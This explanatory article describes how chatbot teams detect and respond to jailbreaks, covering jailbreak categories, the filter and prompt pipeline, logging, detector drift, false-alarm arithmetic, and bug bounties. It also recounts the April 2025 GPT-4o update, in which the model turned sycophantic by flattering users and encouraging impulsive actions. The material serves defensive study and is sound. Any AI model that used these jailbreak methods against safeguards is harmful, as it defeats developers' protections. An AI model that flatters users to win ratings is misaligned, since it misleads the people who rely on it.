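# How chatbot teams respond to jailbreaks: feedback, system prompts, temperature and filters

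## What a jailbreak is and what a chatbot team can change

A chatbot is a language model inside a product. The model is a program that continues text one word or word-fragment at a time, and after its initial, general training it can write about nearly anything in its training data, including weapons, malware and fraud. Developers therefore train it further to refuse some requests, and they add software that blocks some of what the model fails to refuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce output its developer tried to prevent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to at least some jailbreaks. A team that runs a public chatbot can therefore expect repeated jailbreaks, and its options depend on which parts of the product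 it can change and how fast.

### What counts as a jailbreak

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a testable definition of a jailbreak. Suppose a prompt P asks for something the model's safety training taught it to refuse. The attacker submits a modified prompt P′, and the attack succeeds if the reply to P′ answers P. The researchers counted a reply as a success if it was on topic, even if it was inaccurate or useless. A high count of successful jailbreaks therefore shows that refusals failed, but not that anyone obtained dangerous help.

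People also disagree about which safeguard has to fail for an attack to count as a jailbreak. Shortly after Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker announced a jailbreak of it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported the company's reply that getting past the model's own refusals does not disable the filters. A filter, or classifier, is a separate model or rule that reads inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. Both sides had a point, and it helps a team to record which safeguard failed, because the repairs differ.

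Jailbreaks also differ in reach. A universal jailbreak works for many forbidden requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes it from narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour, and from minor ones, which unlock only material that the filters block as a precaution. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the researcher Xander Davies compared a universal jailbreak to a recipe that a user can apply through the many exchanges a harmful project needs. His team, which tests developers' safeguards, broke every system it tested, though for some models the time required rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

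Three other problems can look like jailbreaks. One is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from the direct kind, in which the user types the overriding instructions. NIST points out that the user is often the victim of an indirect injection, in which case banning their account is the wrong response. Microsoft treats indirect injection as one of two families of jailbreak. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a survey of 116 attacks, count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy, so an email that makes an assistant summarise the wrong document would not qualify.

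A system prompt is the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's first message. Leaking it is a matter of confidentiality, and NIST classifies extracting it under privacy, separately from misuse. Some companies regard their prompts as trade secrets, while Anthropic publishes its own and does not try to stop Claude from revealing them.

Finally, a change by the company, such as a new model version or a careless edit to the system prompt, can make a chatbot behave badly even when nobody has attacked it. A rollback, which returns the product to an earlier version, can fix that, but it won't stop a jailbreak that also worked on the earlier version.

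### Why safety training can fail

Wei and colleagues offered two explanations, and NIST now uses both to sort attacks.

The first is that training objectives conflict. Training rewards a model for predicting text, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but a jailbreak can bring them into conflict. Suppose a forbidden request comes with an instruction about the form of the reply that is harmless in itself. Training has penalised the model for ignoring harmless instructions, so it starts the reply in the required form. A refusal would then be an unlikely continuation in ordinary text, so the model goes on to produce the forbidden content.

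Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with 32 requests taken or adapted from developers' safety tests. Without added instructions, the requests got forbidden output 3% of the time. Adding one set of rules about the form of the reply raised that to 25%. Reversing the rules lowered it to zero, so the content of the instructions mattered, not just the presence of extra text.

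The second explanation is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than general training does. A model learns unusual ways of writing from its vast general training data, but its safety examples may include none of them. It can then understand a request written in one of these ways without having learned to refuse it. The best evidence comes from Wei and colleagues, who gave two models the same requests in a standard text encoding. The weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly could not understand them and gave forbidden output for 3%. GPT-4 could understand them and gave forbidden output for 34%. Because the more capable model was more vulnerable to this method, the researchers argued that scale alone would not solve the problem. By the same reasoning, a filter much weaker than the model it guards will miss inputs that only the model can read.

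The researchers could not see how OpenAI or Anthropic had trained their models, so their confirmation was indirect, and the success rates date from 2023. But newer models still show a gap between ordinary safety and resistance to attack. Mia and colleagues found that two small recent models, with no added defence, gave harmful help on fewer than 4% of plainly worded harmful requests. On a different set of requests, nine kinds of jailbreak succeeded 34% of the time on average against an undefended system, and the most effective kind succeeded 76% of the time.

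Most known jailbreaks belong to a few broad kinds:

- In role-play, the user asks the model to speak as a character whose manner conflicts with its safety training.
- With constraints on form, the user sets rules for the reply that make a normal refusal unlikely.
- In disguise, the user puts the request into a code, an altered spelling or a less common language.
- In gradual escalation, the user spreads the request over several turns that each look harmless.
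- In automated search, a program generates and tests inputs, sometimes with a second model as the writer, until one works.

Attacks that combine techniques are harder to stop. In the 2023 tests, techniques that each worked on between a fifth and two fifths of the requests worked on 94% when the researchers combined several of them against GPT-4. Blocking one kind of attack also leaves the others open. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in the set, and it even refused a harmless question framed as the same kind of role-play, which is over-refusal. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack succeeded.

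### The path of a message

A message typically passes through seven stages between the user pressing "send" and the reply appearing. The details vary by product, and some products lack a stage.

The input filter comes first. Its simplest form is a block list of words or patterns that the product rejects. Microsoft lets customers of its cloud AI service keep lists of up to 10,000 terms, and a new term takes effect in about five minutes. A block list matches exact wording, so a paraphrase will usually get past it. Trained filters instead classify text by its meaning. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes filters that grade text for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm on a four-level scale, with a default threshold of "medium" and an optional jailbreak detector. Changing a threshold is quick, but training a filter to recognise a new attack takes longer. Anthropic built one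 for Fable 5 between a US government directive on 12 June 2026 and its announcement on 30 June. The new filter also flagged more harmless coding requests (false positives).

Next the product assembles the text for the model, with the system prompt at the top. The team can edit this prompt without any training, and the new wording can reach new conversations within minutes, although testing it properly takes longer than writing it. The prompt has no special force, because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, as NIST notes. One common precaution is to mark off the user's text so that the model is more likely to treat it as data than as instructions.

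The conversation history comes after the system prompt. A chatbot can generally draw on earlier turns because the product resends the transcript with each new message, along with any web pages or files it has fetched. Gradual escalation depends on those earlier turns, and prompt injections enter through the fetched material. A team can cap the length of a conversation, drop old turns or restrict which outside material is included.

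Then the model runs. Training it further is the most thorough fix and the slowest. It normally takes weeks or more, because new training can change the answers to every other request and the team has to test those again. Switching models is faster. The team can roll back to a version it still has, or use a fallback, which passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic uses a fallback for Fable 5, sending its blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

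The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a sampling step picks one. Temperature is a number that sets how random the pick is. A team can change it in minutes. NIST suggests limiting users' access to such settings, since some attacks work better when users can change them.

An output filter then checks the reply. It can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question, and it can stop a reply partway through. Microsoft's block lists, for example, cut the reply off where a listed term appears. Anthropic reported that its first generation of input and output filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% on the unguarded model to 4.4%. But NIST warns that filters built on language models are open to attack too, and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. A filter on the reply also cannot undo an action the chatbot has already taken with a tool,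 such as sending an email. Mia and colleagues found unsafe plans and tool use behind final replies that looked safe. Microsoft therefore offers two more checkpoints for agents (models that act through tools), one on the request to a tool and one on what the tool returns.

Finally, a team can change what it logs. Microsoft recommends recording the transcript, the system prompt (which it calls the "metaprompt") and the model's replies. Without all three, a team may be unable to tell what input the model received when it went wrong. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to study jailbreaks, and says the policy has hurt it somewhat with customers.

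The table compares these options with those of a deployer, a company that runs a chatbot on a model someone else developed. The speeds are rough, and the best documented are those for the five-minute block list and the Fable 5 filter.

| Stage | What the developer's team can change | Rough speed | What a deployer can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Block list, threshold, the trained filter | Minutes for a list or threshold; days to weeks for training | List and threshold where the service allows; can add its own filter |
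| System prompt | Wording | Minutes, plus testing | Its own prompt |
| Conversation history | Length limits, outside material | Minutes to days | The same |
| Model | Safety training, version in use | Weeks or more for training; much less for a switch | Choice among available models |
| Sampling | Temperature and related settings | Minutes | The same, where the developer exposes them |
| Output filter | Block list, threshold, the trained filter | As for the input filter | As for the input filter |
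| Logs | Contents, retention, alerts | Minutes to days, for future conversations only | Its own records |

A deployer can make most of the fast changes but not the slow ones, such as retraining the model or the developer's filters. If the weakness is in the model or those filters, the deployer must report the jailbreak and wait for a fix. But it controls what its chatbot can access and do. NIST and Microsoft both advise designing the product on the assumption that the model will sometimes produce malicious output. A deployer can follow this advice without changing the model, for example by removing the chatbot's access to customer records or its ability to issue refunds.

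### Why the same input can succeed once and fail the next time

The same message can get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on another, mainly because of sampling, and the two replies can differ from the first word. If the model gives a 90% probability to openings that lead to a refusal and 10% to openings that lead to an answer, most attempts end in refusal. Occasionally the sampler picks an opening that leads to an answer, and the model then tends to continue the reply the way it began.

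Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's response to the same harmful request changes. He gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using five random seeds (the numbers that fix the sequence of chance picks) at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label over the 20 attempts. Replies varied most where the limits were unclear. In the one model he examined by topic, the label changed for 89% of copyright requests and for none of the self-harm requests.

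Even at a temperature of zero, 5% to 12% of the requests still changed label, although the sampler always takes the most probable word at that setting and identical inputs should give identical replies. Larsen attributes this partly to tiny rounding differences in the parallel arithmetic of graphics chips, which can change which of two almost equally probable words is chosen, and partly to inconsistency in the labelling model. The percentages may not carry over to the big chatbots, because his requests contained no jailbreak and his models were far smaller. The mechanism should still apply, because commercial chatbots sample in the same way.

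In a live product, the results may also differ because the earlier conversation was different, or because the company changed a filter or the system prompt between the two attempts.

An attacker can exploit this variation by trying again. If an input works with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An input that works one time in twenty has a 64% chance of working at least once in twenty tries. For the same reason, a jailbreak report may be correct even if the jailbreak fails when an engineer tries it once.

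## Finding jailbreaks in live traffic

A jailbreak may not work a second time, so the best evidence of it is a record of the original exchange. The team also needs software to pick out suspicious exchanges, since nobody can read millions of conversations a day. Microsoft's 2026 guidance on AI incidents warns that teams without such monitoring may first hear of a problem from social media or customer complaints.

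### What to log

A useful log lets an investigator reconstruct both the exchange and the state of the product at the time.

| What to record | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| The full input to the model, including earlier turns and fetched pages or files | See what the model received, which may differ from what the user typed |
| The reply, including any part that a filter cut off | Distinguish a successful jailbreak from a failed attempt |
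| Versions of the model, system prompt and filters, and the temperature | Rerun the exchange under the same conditions and compare behaviour before and after an update |
| Filter scores as well as decisions to block | Find attacks that scored just below the threshold |
| Time | Work out when an attack first appeared and what had recently changed |
| Account, and any tools or files the model used | Link attempts by the same user and see what data was within reach |

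The full input matters most in cases of prompt injection. In a March post on prompt abuse, Microsoft (2026) describes a finance analyst who asks an AI tool to summarise a news article. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the link, the tool copies the whole link into the model's input, and the summary comes out slanted. A log of only the analyst's request would omit the hidden instruction.

For its Copilot assistants, Microsoft logs the user, the time, the application, the model's name and version, and the files the assistant opened. Each prompt also has a yes-or-no flag for a suspected jailbreak attempt. The audit log leaves out the full text of prompts and replies, which investigators have to get from a separate tool, according to TechInformed's account of Microsoft's June 2026 playbook for investigators. In the playbook, a flag means a possible jailbreak, not a confirmed one. Microsoft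 tells investigators to establish first who used the system, when and through which service, then look at what the system accessed, and finally assess the alerts.

### Privacy and short retention

People type sensitive information such as medical details and trade secrets into chatbots, so teams have good reasons to log little and delete logs soon. Microsoft notes that AI products often have minimal logging, short retention and anonymised inputs by default, which leaves investigators with less evidence. It advises teams to resolve this conflict between privacy and investigation before an incident.

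Anthropic automatically deletes prompts and replies after 30 days, unless it needs them for a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. If a researcher reports a jailbreak that has circulated for three months, a team with 30 days of text can look for recent uses, but it can't find out who used the jailbreak first or what they obtained. Keeping details other than the text for longer helps a little. Microsoft, for example, keeps its audit records for non-Microsoft AI applications for 180 days.

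Developers are also looking for ways to monitor traffic without holding customers' text themselves. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was testing a system called Private Safety Processing with early customers. The system looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, while OpenAI retains none of the customer's data. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced its own alternative two weeks later, after pushback from businesses. Under that plan, which Anthropic scheduled to phase in from autumn 2026, automated monitoring continues but customers can keep the retained data in cloud storage they control.

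Both designs protect privacy but make investigation harder. A developer that receives only a signal can't read the exchange to check whether the alarm was right, and it can't run a better detector on past conversations. If the customer holds the text, the developer may need the customer's help to do either.

### Signals that software can watch

A classifier that flags messages instead of blocking them is usually called a detector or monitor. It can score messages one at a time, but some signs of a jailbreak only appear across many messages. Microsoft's guidance lists shifts in filter scores, unusual outputs, sudden increases in user reports, and unexpected behaviour after an update. Thumbs-down ratings and researchers' reports can reveal jailbreaks that software misses.

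A team that counts only blocked messages may overlook an attack that scores just under the filter's threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on one kind of automated attack against Llama 2, a small open model. At a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, the detector caught only 11% of the attacks. At a slightly lower threshold that flagged 7.6%, it caught all of them. Most of the attacks therefore scored in a narrow band below the first threshold. A team that charted all its filter scores, not just the blocks, would have had a good chance of noticing them.

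Software can track how often the model refuses requests that the input filter rates as risky. If this rate drops, either the model has changed or users have found a way around its training. Software can also look for replies in unusual forms, such as long stretches of encoded text, though some of these come from harmless programming work.

Repeated text is another sign of a jailbreak. Universal jailbreaks often spread as a fixed text with a gap for the user's request. Software can group prompts that share long passages or have similar meanings, then alert the team when a group grows quickly across many accounts. Prompts from businesses that reuse a template will also form large groups, so the team needs filter scores or sample replies to tell which groups are jailbreaks.

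Repetition within one account may mean someone is retrying an attack until it works. Microsoft's playbook suggests checking any user with more than 50 Copilot events in an hour, but warns that heavy users, automated workflows and testing can produce the same pattern.

After an update, a team can compare all these rates between the old and new versions. The comparison is fairer if a random share of users gets the new version first, because both versions then receive traffic from the same day.

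Length and complexity are poor signals of a jailbreak. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real users' jailbreaks were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations on a broad set of measures. It also found that newer models gave fewer toxic replies even though users' attempts held steady. A team should therefore count attempts and successes separately, or it may mistake steady interest in jailbreaking for a failing defence.

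### How a detector goes out of date

New jailbreaks replace old ones, so a detector trained on old examples gradually misses more. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly this happens and tested whether a detector can keep up without people labelling new examples.

Their dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. The harmless queries came from real users of a public chatbot, but most of the jailbreaks did not come from live traffic. The researchers took 76 jailbreak texts from archived copies of a website where users voted on which ones worked. From these, they drew ten a day at random, 3,000 in all, favouring texts that were popular or rising fast. Nearly all the rest came from online forums, and the researchers checked those by hand. If a jailbreak lacked a forbidden request, they added one.

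A small language model was trained to detect jailbreaks using human-labeled data from the first month, then left unchanged. Over the next nine months, its false negatives rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Next the researchers retrained the detector every week on its own labels. The current version labelled the new messages, and they added these to the training set as if every label were correct. With the threshold set so that 0.1% of harmless queries raised an alarm, the unchanged detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the retrained one missed 0.3%. Retraining on human labels for every message did no better.

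The detector could improve by learning from its own classifications because jailbreaks changed slowly. A new jailbreak usually resembled the old ones closely enough for the current detector to recognise it, and training on it helped the detector recognise the next variation.

The method needs enough human labels at the start and plenty of data for retraining. When Piet and colleagues began with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector could no longer reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a 1% false positive rate, it missed 2.5% of jailbreaks, slightly more than the 2.0% missed by a detector they never retrained. When they started with a full month of labels but retrained only on the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, misses rose from 0.2% to 2.2%.

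The successful version trained each week on everything collected since the start. A team that deletes text after 30 days would therefore need permission to keep a training sample longer, or would have to test whether a month of data is enough.

Self-labelling also fails if a completely new kind of attack appears, because the detector will label it harmless. Piet and colleagues therefore built a separate monitor that tests what a suspect prompt can do:

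1. The monitor selects exchanges in which the reply looks harmful.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the forbidden request inside it.
3. The monitor combines the suspected jailbreak with ten other forbidden requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model.
4. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor labels the prompt a jailbreak.

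At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies, while the retrained detector caught 99.8% of all jailbreaks. On two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the dataset, the monitor caught 51% and 79% of the successful attempts, while the detector caught 10% and 14%. The monitor needs ten more replies from a model for each suspect prompt, so it is better suited to finding new attacks for analysts than to blocking messages as they arrive. By design, it also ignores jailbreaks that work for only one request.

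A chatbot team in 2026 has a harder problem than the one in this study. The attacks date from 2023, people wrote them by hand, and each fits in a single message. The attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it. An attacker who knew about it could send messages the detector mislabels, and the next week's training might reinforce the mistake. Because 76 texts supplied 3,000 of the jailbreaks, many later examples also repeated wording the detector had already seen. The 0.3% miss rate is therefore probably too optimistic for live use. The rise in misses over nine months is more reliable, since repeated texts and passive attackers would make a detector's decline look milder than it is.

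### Monitoring at full scale in 2026

Results published in 2026 come closer to live conditions. Many of them concern probes, small classifiers that use the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that having a second language model read every conversation can double the cost. The usual compromise is to run a probe on everything and send only the doubtful cases to a language model.

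Anthropic tried this arrangement on traffic to its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, using a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported that the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier and that the complete system flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. The new system looks only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a team that also monitors for fraud or malware should expect more flags. The 0.05% is not a false positive rate, because it includes any real jailbreaks.

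Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used the same approach to detect hacking requests to Gemini. When they passed about 8% of cases to a language model, the probes and the model together made fewer errors than the model alone, although the margin of error was wide. The main difficulty was long inputs, because probes trained on short prompts raised too many false alarms on them, and averaging over a long document could hide a few harmful lines. New probe designs reduced this problem but did little against attackers who adapt. Google now uses probes in Gemini.

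Agents are harder to monitor because a session can run for hours. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for a Reflection AI model. The probe updates its score with every word fragment, so it can raise an alarm while the model is still writing. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless sessions. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%. It slowed the model's output by 0.6% in a test with 64 simultaneous users and one extra graphics chip.

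Frequent checks create more chances for a false alarm. If each check of a harmless message has an independent 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, a session with 50 checks has a 4.9% chance of at least one. A team should therefore measure false positives per session as well as per message.

A team should also test detectors on its own traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set a detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, it flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold with real users' prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, but on Llama 2 the average share of attacks caught fell from 97% to 57%. With false positives limited to about 1%, none of the four detectors that read a model's internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks on average.

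Those figures are far below the 99.7% that Piet and colleagues reached at a stricter limit. One likely reason is that they trained their detector on attacks much like those in the test, while Tehabsim and colleagues tested their detectors on many kinds of attack missing from the training data. Averages can also hide a complete failure on one kind of attack, so a team should track each kind separately.

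### Why most alarms are false

Even an excellent detector raises mostly false alarms when jailbreaks are rare. If a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 10,000 is a jailbreak, it has 1,000 jailbreaks and 9,999,000 harmless conversations. A detector with the error rates of Piet and colleagues' retrained detector would catch 997 of the jailbreaks and miss 3, but it would also flag 9,999 harmless conversations, or 0.1% of them. Only 9% of its 10,996 alarms would be real.

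Let p be the share of conversations that are jailbreaks, d the share of jailbreaks the detector catches, and f the detector's false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is then pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). This share depends heavily on f and on p, which a team rarely knows. The table keeps d at 99.7% and varies p and f.

| Jailbreaks among conversations | False positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
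|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9,970 | 9,990 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 997 | 9,999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 997 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

Catching more jailbreaks hardly changes these shares. The detector that Piet and colleagues never retrained would give 958 true alarms instead of 997, with the same 9,999 false ones, so about 9% of its alarms would still be real. Reviewers' workload depends mainly on the false positive rate, but retraining is still worthwhile because it cuts missed jailbreaks from 42 a day to 3.

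At two minutes an alarm, reviewing 10,996 alarms takes about 370 hours a day, or 46 people working eight-hour shifts. A second automatic check can reduce this workload. If it keeps 95% of the true alarms and removes 95% of the false ones, reviewers receive 947 true alarms and 500 false ones, so 65% of the alarms they review are true. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, which is a reason to pair a probe with a classifier.

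Reviewers can also handle a group of near-identical prompts with one decision and start with the most dangerous requests. Reading a random sample of the conversations that raised no alarm would almost never turn up a missed jailbreak, because only 3 of the nearly 10 million in this example contain one.

Automatic bans need much stronger evidence than one alarm. In the example, banning users after every alarm would lead to about ten bans over harmless conversations for each real jailbreak. The risk to each user also grows with use. If each harmless conversation has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, someone who has one such conversation a day has a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

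Requiring several alarms before a ban helps less against false alarms than this arithmetic suggests, because the same people tend to trigger them repeatedly. A security engineer may ask suspicious-looking questions every working day, and Kramár and colleagues note that harmful hacking requests closely resemble common defensive ones.

A correct alarm also doesn't prove that the user meant harm. The survey *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) found that many people jailbreak chatbots to explore their limits, for entertainment, or to get information the chatbot refused to give. Permanently banning users who were only curious would be harsh.

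Mistaken bans happen in large numbers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million in Anthropic's figures for the previous six months. These bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, and Anthropic does not give a separate number for jailbreaks. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number of appeals. The error rate among all bans could be higher or lower, since few banned users appealed. For a single alarm, a team can block the reply or use a fallback model, which harms a wrongly flagged user far less than a ban, and reserve bans for serious or repeated attempts that a person has reviewed.

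## Using user feedback and outside reports

Monitoring software mostly catches failures like the ones its builders expected. Users and outside researchers find others, and some report them to the company. A chatbot team receives these reports in five main ways.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up and down | Changes in satisfaction soon after an update | Successful jailbreaks, and the reason for a rating |
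| Report buttons | Harmful replies that upset or endangered the user | Replies that only a satisfied attacker saw |
| Social media | Techniques that are spreading, and behaviour that surprises ordinary users | Techniques that people keep to themselves, and often the full input |
| Bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws | Jailbreaks that take skill and time to find | Harms outside the programme's scope, and finders who reject its terms |
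| Private reports from researchers | Failures nobody at the company thought to look for | Whatever no researcher has studied |

### Ratings, report buttons and public posts

User ratings are a poor way to detect jailbreaks because the person giving the rating is often the attacker. Attackers have no reason to press thumbs-down when a jailbreak works, and may even press thumbs-up. They may also press thumbs-down when the model refuses, so a successful fix can lower the ratings. Ratings also fall when the model starts refusing harmless requests, so after a fix the team has to read some of the low-rated refusals to find out whether the complaints come from attackers or from users with harmless requests.

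Jailbreaks are also too rare to show up in the totals. In the earlier example, 1,000 of 10 million daily conversations are jailbreaks. If users rate 1% of conversations and give a tenth of those a thumbs-down, the team receives about 10,000 thumbs-down a day. Only about ten of the jailbreaks would be rated, so even if all ten got a thumbs-down, they would make up one in a thousand of the total.

Ratings are more useful when combined with filter scores. A thumbs-up on a reply that the output filter scored as harmful is worth reviewing because it may indicate a successful jailbreak, though some of these ratings will come from people writing violent fiction.

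Report buttons work best when the user is the victim, as with a prompt injection or an unprompted disturbing reply. Attackers don't report themselves, so having few reports is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe.

Social media posts reveal jailbreaks that attackers want to show off, but the claims are hard to check. SecurityWeek reported that when the hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, the evidence included screenshots and an alleged copy of the model's system prompt. A screenshot may leave out earlier turns, and it can't show how many attempts failed. The team needs the exact input and time to find the original exchange in its logs.

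Public posts also include only some of the jailbreaks people have found. 0DIN, a bounty programme independent of Anthropic, had 11 working bypasses of Fable 5 on the day the model was released, while the press was discussing one. The number of bypasses it counted for successive Anthropic models fell from 130 to 91 to 11, which suggests progress, although testers had spent much less time with the newest model.

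### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This was a behaviour failure and not a jailbreak, because nobody had attacked the model.

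The cause was partly how OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. After a model's general training, OpenAI trains it on examples of ideal replies and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on these ratings. It also changed the use of fresher data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations.

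Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI gave no measurements of how much each change contributed.

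Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's sets of test questions. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

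OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the company had no pre-launch test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Managers therefore had to weigh a few testers' unease against good metrics. They decided to launch, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours so as to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first, much shorter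 statement on the incident.

OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and improve its other tests.
- It would give more weight to expert testers' impressions.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before the general release.
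- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected users to notice little.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post named after OpenAI's, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared the company's account to a good report on a service outage. He thought its biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers. A vague warning from several experienced people is a good reason to delay a launch for a week and find out what is bothering them. The mistake is easier to see with hindsight, though, since testers must sometimes feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine.

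### Feedback as an alarm and as a training target

OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data helped cause the problem, while user feedback after the launch helped the company notice it. When a team uses ratings to spot problems, a person investigates any change and decides what it means, so a misleading rating mostly wastes time. When the team trains the model on ratings, the model learns whatever patterns they contain, including users' taste for flattery.

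A small example with invented scores shows how an extra signal can change the result. Suppose the main reward signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs make up a share w of the total reward, the scores are:

- frank reply: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w
- flattering reply: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

Once w exceeds one third, training rewards the flattering reply more than the frank one, even though the main signal still scores the frank reply higher. A team that looks at each signal separately could miss this.

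Training a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also makes those ratings a weaker test of the model. OpenAI's A/B tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained partly to win users' approval will tend to do well on these measures whether or not its replies have improved. The expert testers were a more independent check because their judgement had not been part of the reward.

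It is unclear how new this use of ratings was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI, after collecting thumbs ratings for years, seemed to be using them this way for the first time. Yet OpenAI's first statement described user signals such as thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches models to apply its principles. The company did not plan to stop using feedback in training, but said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce the appeal of momentary flattery, though long-term satisfaction is slower to measure and still only a proxy for good behaviour.

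If jailbreak attackers approve of forbidden answers and disapprove of refusals, a team that trains on raw ratings will reward the model for answering forbidden requests. The team can exclude ratings from conversations that its filters flagged, but ratings from jailbreaks that the filters missed will stay in the training data. It can also use some feedback only for monitoring.

### How companies receive and pay for reports

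Some companies pay people to search for jailbreaks systematically, because most users lack the skill and patience to do so. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past the company's filters. Researchers apply through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. Those accepted get a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a system with the same model and filters as Anthropic's most advanced public product. A jailbreak must work across the set, and the payment depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are.

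This grading avoids a weakness of the success counts in the first section, which included replies that were on-topic but useless. The programme also lets Anthropic test its monitoring by checking whether its detectors flagged the successful attacks in the reports.

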